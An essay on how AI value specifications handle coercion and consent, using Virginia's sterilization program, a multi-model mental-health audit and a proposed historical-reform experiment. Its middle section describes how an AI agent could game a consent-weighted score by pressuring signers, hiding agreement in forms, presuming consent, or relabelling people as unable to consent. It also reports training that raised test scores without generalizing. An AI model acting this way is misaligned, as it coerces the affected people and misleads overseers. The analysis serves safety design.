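Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether people consented to a harm, how likely, severe and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Its example of consent is a user who wants information that could be dangerous only to that user, so Claude has to work out how to treat people outside the conversation. Considering vulnerability should help, although Virginia's officials thought Buck's supposed vulnerability was a reason to sterilize her.

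Anthropic lets Claude reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but wants it to act conventionally by default. If an argument's conclusion seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should suspect the argument. This policy protects well against clever arguments for new kinds of coercion, but much less well against coercion that is already socially accepted. A model following it in 1927 would have found judges, doctors and newspapers on Virginia's side on forced sterilization, and in 1850 the policy might have kept a model from helping someone escape slavery.

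In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version has five values, including human agency and harm minimization. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. At the Virginia Colony, Albert Priddy would have typed the instructions. His patients' agency would have counted only if the model gave weight to people who had told it nothing. Harm minimization gives the model a reason to do so, but only if it recognizes sterilization as a harm.

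Mental health care would be a good place to test how models respond to such guidance, because the law still permits compulsory treatment there. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) put 19 cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. Each case was written in three versions, as a clinician, a family caregiver and the patient would describe it. The five questions ask what the model would recommend, either in general or for medication, therapy, procedures and apps, but none asks whether to treat a patient who refuses.

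Even so, the audit shows that the advice depends heavily on who seems to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question was simply what the model would recommend, the drug came up in 92 percent of answers to clinicians, 36 percent of answers to caregivers and 18 percent of answers to patients. Some of this difference is sensible, since only a clinician can prescribe the drug. But if models are also readier to discuss compulsion with a superintendent than with the patient, a test that uses only one speaker won't detect that. The same design could check for it by presenting a patient's refusal of an operation in three versions, told by the superintendent, a relative and the patient.

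A model trained to recognize every case like Virginia's might still miss other kinds of coercion. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

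Teaching a model why a refusal matters is therefore more likely to work than giving it a list of condemned programs, but it may still fail. The dilemmas in that test were fictional, and the people who labeled them thought they knew the right answers, whereas raters lack that confidence when a reform is new.

### Consent that exists on paper

When a score depends on consent, anyone who wants a high score has a reason to produce records of consent. Suppose a program does 40 units of harm, and harm counts three times as much when the person hasn't agreed. Without consent, the program loses 120 points. Halving the harm would reduce the loss by 60 points, while getting everyone to sign a form would reduce it by 80 without making anyone better off.

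Officials in the sterilization programs coerced people into consenting by making release or food depend on a signature. An AI agent could do the same more politely, by asking repeatedly until people gave in or by putting the agreement inside a form they had to complete for another reason.

Consent can be presumed without any form, as it was under the former English rule on marital rape. A modern system might treat silence as agreement, or predict that a person would have agreed and record the prediction. Even if accurate on average, the prediction could be wrong about the people who minded most.

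The remaining way to hide coercion is to relabel the people being coerced, as Britain did when it renamed slaves "apprentices". The most effective label is "unable to consent", because a refusal can then be treated as a symptom and someone else can consent on the person's behalf. An AI system that learned to score well by classifying more people as unable to consent would be repeating what Virginia did.

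A signature should count only if the person could have refused without being punished, and the best evidence of that is what happened to people who did refuse. If nobody refused, there is reason for suspicion. Most of the Soviet households in collective farms left in the spring of 1930, once it was safer to refuse. A developer could run a similar test by having someone independent offer a random sample of signers a private chance to withdraw. If 30 out of 100 withdrew, the score should treat roughly 30 percent of the remaining signatures as invalid. When the signatures are for surgery, signers must get this chance before the operation.

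People who really can't consent need a different rule, which could be adapted from medical research. A reward signal would count a guardian's agreement only when the treatment is mainly for the patient's own benefit and the guardian doesn't depend on whoever proposed it.

### Does the rule coerce the user?

A developer who builds in a penalty on coercion is also imposing a moral view, perhaps on millions of users who never agreed to it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, take this objection seriously, using the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that if this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are coercing the user, and the AI is only their means of doing so.

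Whether an AI shopping assistant that won't buy meat is coercing its user depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily buy meat in person or through another AI is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the user might be coerced. The right of exit matters here, as it did on collective farms.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that nobody has the certainty about moral truth that could justify imposing it. Letting the affected people decide democratically is meant to make up for this lack of certainty. They see two difficulties with this. Any vote or discussion needs rules, which some people may reasonably reject, and whatever everyone can accept may be too minimal to constrain an AI system much. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and preventing AI monopolies, so that people can choose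 among systems with different values.

Letting users choose between models protects them, but it weakens the protection for everyone else. If one model had refused to help Priddy draft a sterilization order, he could have switched to another, but his patients could not have switched superintendents. Democratic control has a similar problem, since the inmates covered by Virginia's sterilization law had no say in passing it. A vote on an AI's values would need some way to include children, people in institutions and others who can't simply turn up and vote.

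The objection is therefore strongest against rules that protect users from their own choices, such as the ban on meat, and weak against rules that protect third parties. If a model won't help an official override someone's refusal, the official loses a convenience. Under the definition of coercion used for reforms, that loss isn't coercion, because the official was never entitled to the help.

### An experiment

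Researchers could use old-text models to test whether a coercion penalty would have helped at the time. They could draw reform bills proposed before 1931 at random from complete lists until they had 100 that a panel of historians now classes as errors and 100 that it classes as corrections. Other historians, who hadn't seen the panel's verdicts, would describe each bill and the practice it was meant to change, using only documents from the time and leaving out names and places.

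The researchers would then build a reward model from talkie's base version, which has not been through the training with Claude. They would have it compare answers to unrelated moral questions and train the reward model on its choices, so that the scores reflected old text as far as possible. Each reform's score would be its own score minus that of the existing practice, so that leaving people in slavery did not count as harmless. They would compare four versions:

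| Version | What it adds to the score | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Nothing | How well period judgment does alone |
| Judged consent | A penalty when the old-text model decides that people who had consent to give did not give it | Whether the model recognizes the coercion |
| Checked facts | A penalty set by a fixed rule from the model's answers about who ordered what and what happened to people who refused | Whether facts work where verdicts fail |
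| Placebo | A penalty of the same average size on cost to taxpayers | Whether any extra penalty would have done as well |

The measure of success is how often a randomly chosen correction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Guessing would give 50 percent. To stand out from chance, a result would have to be about 8 percentage points above that with 200 reforms, and about 15 points above it with only 60.

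If the version with checked facts did well but the version with judged consent did no better than the plain one, the old-text model could identify the force but not the person's right to refuse. The Buck case suggests we should expect this result. If the placebo did as well as the checked-facts or judged-consent version, the coercion penalty itself would add no benefit.

The researchers should choose the size of the penalty using labor and farming laws, then test it on medical and school laws to see whether it works on unfamiliar cases. Beforehand, they should ask talkie what became of each reform and drop any whose outcome has leaked into its training data. TypewriterLM could serve as a check on laws passed after 1913. The researchers should also run the whole procedure on the modern twin. If it did much better than talkie even with names and places removed, the penalty might work only for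 raters who already know how the reforms were later judged.

Where the words of the people affected survive, as in George Mallory's letters to Priddy, the researchers could also score the reform with and without those words in the description, to see whether leaving them out changes the score. A large difference would be a reason for developers to routinely show raters such testimony.

talkie-lm has released both talkie and its twin for controlled comparisons, so the computing would be fairly cheap. Most of the cost would be paying historians to describe 200 reforms without giving away how they turned out.
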